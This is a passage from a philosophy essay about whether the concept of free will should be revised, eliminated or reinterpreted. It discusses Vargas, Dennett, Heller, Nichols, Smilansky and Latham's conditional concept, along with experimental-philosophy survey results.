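Manuel Vargas has the most detailed plan for repairing the concept. He is a revisionist, meaning that he thinks we should keep the term "free will" but change what we mean by it. In *Building Better Beings* (2013), he separates what we do mean by the term from what we should mean. He concedes a lot to the critics about what we do mean. Shepherd quotes him as saying that "we have diverse intuitions", some of them compatibilist and others incompatibilist. Vargas bases what we should mean on what we need the concept for, which is deciding whom to praise and blame. He thinks praise and blame are worth having because they help people become better at noticing moral reasons and acting on them. He therefore argues that the control that matters is the ability to recognise and respond to such reasons, which people could have even if determinism is true.

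For Dana, the repair would mean keeping something like her first rule and dropping the second. She would still blame Ruth for knowingly eating a colleague's soup and excuse her if Ruth had mistaken it for her own. If Dana dropped the first rule instead, and Galen Strawson is right that nobody could have the final say about their own values, she would have to excuse everyone.

Vargas's critics object that good effects are the wrong kind of reason for blaming someone, since blaming an innocent person might have good effects too. Vargas can answer that the effects justify the general practice, not each act of blame. Similarly, a referee awards a penalty because a player committed a foul, even though the rule exists because it improves the game. This answer rules out blaming the innocent, but it is less satisfying to a guilty person who wants to know why they should suffer so that people in general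 become more considerate.

Vargas has also described a difficulty for theories like his own. *Introduction* (Deery, 2022) summarises a paper in which Vargas and Henry Argetsinger point out that everyday judgments of responsibility partly reflect biases. A theory that follows these judgments closely will inherit their mistakes, but a theory that departs from them may lose its authority. Dana might reasonably ask why she should blame people by rules she never accepted. Argetsinger and Vargas conclude that a theory must both identify the features that make people responsible and explain what justifies holding them responsible.

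Shepherd compares this kind of repair to what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, which means replacing an everyday concept with a more precise and useful one. Carnap cared less about preserving the old content than about whether the new concept served its purpose. This works well in science, where researchers largely agree that they want accurate predictions. People disagree much more about what the concept of free will is for. Those who think it is meant to justify deserved suffering will say that Vargas's concept doesn't serve that purpose.

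### When a repair changes the subject

In *Elbow Room: The Varieties of Free Will Worth Wanting* (1984), Dennett argues that people want to be able to foresee what will happen, avoid harm, resist temptation and learn from their mistakes, and that they can do all of this in a deterministic universe. Suppose Ruth has these abilities and every reason she can think of favours the soup. The unconditional ability to do otherwise would let her order the salad anyway, with exactly the same reasons, and it is hard to see why she should want that. Dennett agrees with Harris that one popular notion, of a soul or inner self that chooses independently of all causes, is an "incoherent and socially malignant illusion", and he thinks we lose nothing of value by giving it up.

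The usual reply is that Dennett has changed the subject, which Harris meant to suggest when he compared him to someone who identifies Atlantis with Sicily. In *Brother Blackford criticizes my take on free will* (2012), Coyne called most compatibilist definitions "face-saving devices" that prop up our feeling of autonomy. The philosopher Russell Blackford answered that this was too cynical and that his own leaning towards compatibilism was sincere. Neither Coyne's suspicion about motives nor Blackford's sincerity settles whether the new definition captures the old subject.

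Kane's reply is better because he addresses Dennett's own question of which kinds of freedom are worth wanting. He grants that many kinds worth wanting are compatible with determinism, but says that at least one is not. People may want some of the credit for what they become to belong to them and not to their upbringing. The abilities Dennett describes don't guarantee this, since a good upbringing might have produced all of them.

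McCormick denies that changing the subject is always a fault. It is a fault when philosophers do it silently and still claim to be answering the old question. But they mislead nobody if they say openly that the old word referred to nothing and propose using it for something similar that does exist.

Whether the new concept is similar enough to the old one depends on what people used the old one for. Dennett's concept lets us distinguish Ruth's theft from an honest mistake, decide whom to trust and make sense of planning. For these purposes, it hardly changes the subject. But it can't replace the old concept in an argument that eternal torment could be just. The difficult cases lie in between, such as a long prison sentence that a judge imposes partly to deter others and partly because the offender deserves it.

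### Robot cats

Another way to keep the word is to deny that our beliefs determine what it refers to. In 1962 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined discovering that all the things we call cats are robots controlled from Mars. He thought we should then say that cats are robots, not that there are no cats. People use "cat" for whatever kind the familiar examples belong to, and they can be badly wrong about it.

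Heller (1996), in *The mad scientist meets the robot cats*, applies this to free action. Philosophers often refute compatibilist definitions with stories about mad scientists. If someone defines a free act as one that comes from desires the person approves of, a critic can imagine a scientist who secretly implants both the desire and the approval. The victim's act meets the definition but doesn't seem free. Heller points out that such a story shows only that the definition doesn't match our concept. Compatibilism could still be true of free actions themselves, just as cats could turn out to be robots even though our concept of a cat doesn't include being a robot. On this view, we should start with familiar examples, such as Ruth's order at lunch, and investigate what they have in common. *Naturally Free Action* (Deery 2021) defends a similar view, that the concept of free will refers to a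 real kind of human behaviour, which could exist even if determinism is true.

If Heller is right, people could have free will even if their beliefs about it are contradictory, just as someone can own a cat while holding contradictory beliefs about cats.

In *Free Acts and Robot Cats* (2001), Russell Daw and Torin Alter reply that "free" doesn't work like "cat". Van Inwagen had already described a case that shows the difference, in which Martians have implanted a device in every human brain at birth, and the device causes every decision we make. If familiar examples settled what "free" refers to, we should conclude that free actions are the ones caused by these devices. Most people would surely say instead that nobody had ever acted freely.

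The surveys suggest that both sides are partly right. Cova's participants denied that Bill acted freely when a neuroscientist took over his body, but most of Vonasch's participants still granted John free will when they imagined discovering that nobody has a soul. People evidently revise their idea of free action in response to some discoveries but take others to show that there is no free action. Heller's argument helps compatibilists only if discovering that determinism is true would be like discovering that nobody has a soul, and an incompatibilist will say it would be more like discovering the Martians.

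### Two readings of "free will does not exist"

Perhaps the word works in both ways. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon argue in *Ambiguous Reference* that words for natural kinds, such as "water", sometimes refer to whatever fits an associated description and sometimes to whatever kind people originally applied the word to, depending on the conversation. There is some experimental support for this. Tobia, Newman and Knobe asked about a liquid that looks, tastes and quenches thirst exactly like water but has a different chemical composition. They concluded that people classify such things by two sets of criteria, one for surface features and the other for deeper causes.

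Nichols extends the proposal to free will. When Galen Strawson says free will doesn't exist, he means that nothing fits the description people associate with it, which is true if the description is contradictory. When Vargas says free will exists but isn't what we thought, he means the real ability people have been talking about, and this may also be true. On this view, the two philosophers don't disagree about whether free will exists, although their sentences seem to contradict each other. Nichols thinks we may choose between the readings according to our practical interests.

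Caruso (2015), in *Free Will Eliminativism*, argues that free will doesn't exist on either reading. If people introduced the term by pointing to something, he thinks it was most likely the experience of acting freely, which is very basic and which people had long before anyone had a theory about responding to reasons. Nichols himself says that this experience mistakenly represents our choices as undetermined. If so, the term never referred to anything real, even if nobody attached a description to it.

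McCormick replies that Caruso brings in a description after all, because he assumes that the people who introduced the term were pointing specifically at undetermined choice. They might equally have been pointing at something else in the same experience, such as deciding for reasons. McCormick adds that even if the first attempt to name something failed, speakers could have attached the term to something real later. Caruso's argument also depends on what deciding feels like, and the evidence about that is mixed.

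McCormick nevertheless rejects the view that both sides are right. She imagines a scholar in Salem who uses "witch" for herbal healers, while everyone else uses it for people who have made a pact with Satan. When the scholar says "there are witches", the statement is true, but a neighbour who overhears it may get someone killed. She concludes that we have to choose one reading for everyone, and for free will she chooses the one on which it exists, to protect victims. But her example seems to favour the opposite choice. We should avoid saying that there are witches because listeners may misunderstand and harm people. If judges hear "free will exists" and infer that offenders deserve to suffer, we have the same reason to be careful.

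Choosing a reading also leaves the harder questions open. In *Replies to McKenna Pereboom Kane*, Balaguer argues that we learn nothing about how human decisions work by finding the correct definition of "free will". Once philosophers have described the conditional ability, the unconditional ability and the other candidates, they can investigate which ones people have without deciding which to call "free will". They can then ask which, if any, would justify blame.

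### Leaving the belief alone

Saul Smilansky thinks that learning the truth about free will might do people more harm than staying mistaken about it. In *Free Will and Illusion* (2000), he accepts both that nobody is ultimately responsible for being the person they are and that compatibilists have found distinctions worth keeping, such as the difference between an ordinary thief and someone with a compulsion to steal. People can't comfortably hold both thoughts at once, but most avoid the problem because they wrongly believe in a deeper kind of freedom. Smilansky thinks this belief is mostly beneficial. Without it, officials might care less about whether the people they punish are innocent, wrongdoers might feel less remorse, and people might take less pride in what they achieve. He warns against dispelling the illusion, but he doesn't propose spreading it, since it is already widespread.

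One objection is that this policy is condescending. It is also hard to defend in public, because explaining why people should keep their illusion threatens the illusion. Smilansky could reply that few people read philosophy books, and that even fewer would change how they feel about their neighbours after reading one. But if the belief is that robust, there is hardly any need for a policy to protect it.

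Smilansky's case also depends on whether disbelief would do harm. In 2008 Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported that students cheated more on an arithmetic test after reading a passage that denied free will. But Monroe and colleagues point out that a large project to repeat 100 well-known psychology studies failed to reproduce this result, and that other researchers have had similar difficulties. Monroe and colleagues suggest that weakening people's belief in free will has little or no effect on how they judge wrongdoers. These findings are only partly reassuring, because a few minutes' reading may barely affect someone's belief, whereas Smilansky worries about a whole society losing it for good.

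### A concept that depends on which universe is ours

Latham thinks that no such loss could happen. Latham (2019), in *The Conceptual Impossibility of Free Will Error Theory*, develops a suggestion by Roskies and Nichols that the ordinary concept is conditional:

- If our universe is undetermined and people have the powers that libertarians describe, then free will is those powers, and nobody in any universe could have it without them.
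- If our universe is determined and people have the powers that compatibilists describe, then those powers are enough.

Whether people in some imaginary determined universe have free will therefore depends on what our own universe is like.

| | Do people in an undetermined universe have free will? | Do people in a determined universe have free will? |
|---|---|---|
| If ours is undetermined | Yes | No |
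| If ours is determined | Yes | Yes |

Suppose Dana believes that our universe is undetermined. She can say both that nobody in a distant determined universe is free and that we would still be free if physicists discovered that our universe is determined. The two answers are consistent because they belong to different rows of the table. Latham notes that van Inwagen takes a similar position at the end of *An Essay on Free Will*, where he writes that we should become compatibilists if science ever gave us compelling reasons to believe in determinism.

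Latham tested the idea in a survey. The table gives the prediction for each group alongside what participants said.

| Participants believe our universe is | They judge | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetermined | Our universe, as undetermined | Free | Free |
| Undetermined | Another universe, which is determined | Not free | Not free |
| Undetermined | Our universe, supposing it is determined | Free | Unsure |
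| Determined | Our universe, as determined | Free | Free |
| Determined | A determined universe, supposing ours is undetermined | Not free | Unsure |

The two "unsure" results matter most because they come from the questions that best distinguish a conditional concept from its rivals. Latham explains them by saying that people can't entirely set aside what they believe about our universe. On this view, someone who believes it is undetermined but tries to suppose otherwise will feel drawn to both answers. That may be right, but participants would also be unsure if they had conflicting intuitions of the kind Knobe describes, or if they had lost track of a question with one supposition inside another.

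A conditional concept would make some of the conflicting survey results consistent, but not all. It could explain why most people call Jeremy free in Supercomputer, which takes place in our future, but deny that people in Universe A can be free. It can't explain why people excuse everyone in Universe A but blame Bill, since Bill lives in Universe A too. It also doesn't explain why most students called Jill free in Rollback, which describes an imaginary universe.

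Latham also has an argument for the conceptual impossibility thesis that doesn't rely on surveys. He compares free and unfree acts to water and ice. Chemists have good reason to classify both as H2O, but anyone who orders a glass of water and gets a glass of ice will notice the difference. Similarly, even if all our actions are determined, we care whether a friend trod on our foot on purpose or because somebody pushed her. One concept of free will tracks this difference, which plainly exists. Latham allows that there may be a second concept that tracks the deeper causes of our actions, on which nobody would be free if determinism is true, but he doubts that anyone has a use for it.

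Eliminativists do have a use for it, because they think those deeper causes matter to whether anyone deserves to suffer. Latham assumes that our practice of sorting free acts from unfree ones is not defective and shouldn't be revised, and leaves defending that assumption for another paper. Eliminativists can accept that the everyday difference is real and still deny that it justifies everything people do because of it.

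In his book *Indirect Freedom* (2025), Latham combines the conditional concept with a claim about unconscious processes. According to The Experimental Philosophy Blog's summary, an action can be free if ordinary conscious thought causes it, or if it results from an unconscious process that conscious thought has shaped. A driver who brakes before having time to think might act freely in the second way because of years of deliberate practice. This part of the theory answers neuroscientists who argue that conscious decisions come too late to cause what we do. Their objection is that humans lack free will, not that the concept contradicts itself.

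### Which options surveys could support

| Option | The charge it answers | Survey result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | The requirements contradict one another | People refuse to drop either requirement, and conclude that nobody has free will |
| Revision | A contradiction, a conflict within one person, or a gap | People readily drop one requirement and go on praising and blaming much as before |
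| Reference to a real kind | People have contradictory or false beliefs about free will | People keep calling familiar acts free after learning that the causes are not what they thought |
| Ambiguous reference | One word has two senses | People say that free will exists in one sense but not in another, and feel no need to choose |
| Illusion | The concept is contradictory, or false of us | No survey about meaning; only evidence of how people behave after they lose the belief |
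| Conditional concept | One person's judgments seem to conflict | The same person calls determined people free in our universe but not in another |

If the ordinary concept of free will only has a gap, as May proposes, revising it is a milder step than it sounds. A philosopher who decides whether determined choices count as free would be filling the gap rather than correcting a mistake, much as a cafe owner might decide when lunch ends.

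Researchers could test several of these options in one study. They could persuade participants for the length of an interview that our universe is determined, check that they had understood, and then ask them to choose between "nobody has ever acted freely", "people act freely, but free will isn't what I thought" and "it depends what you mean". They could also ask whether Bill should serve a shorter sentence. If most people chose the second answer and thought his sentence should stay the same, revisionists would know that the public would accept their revised concept, but they would still have to show that Bill deserves the sentence.
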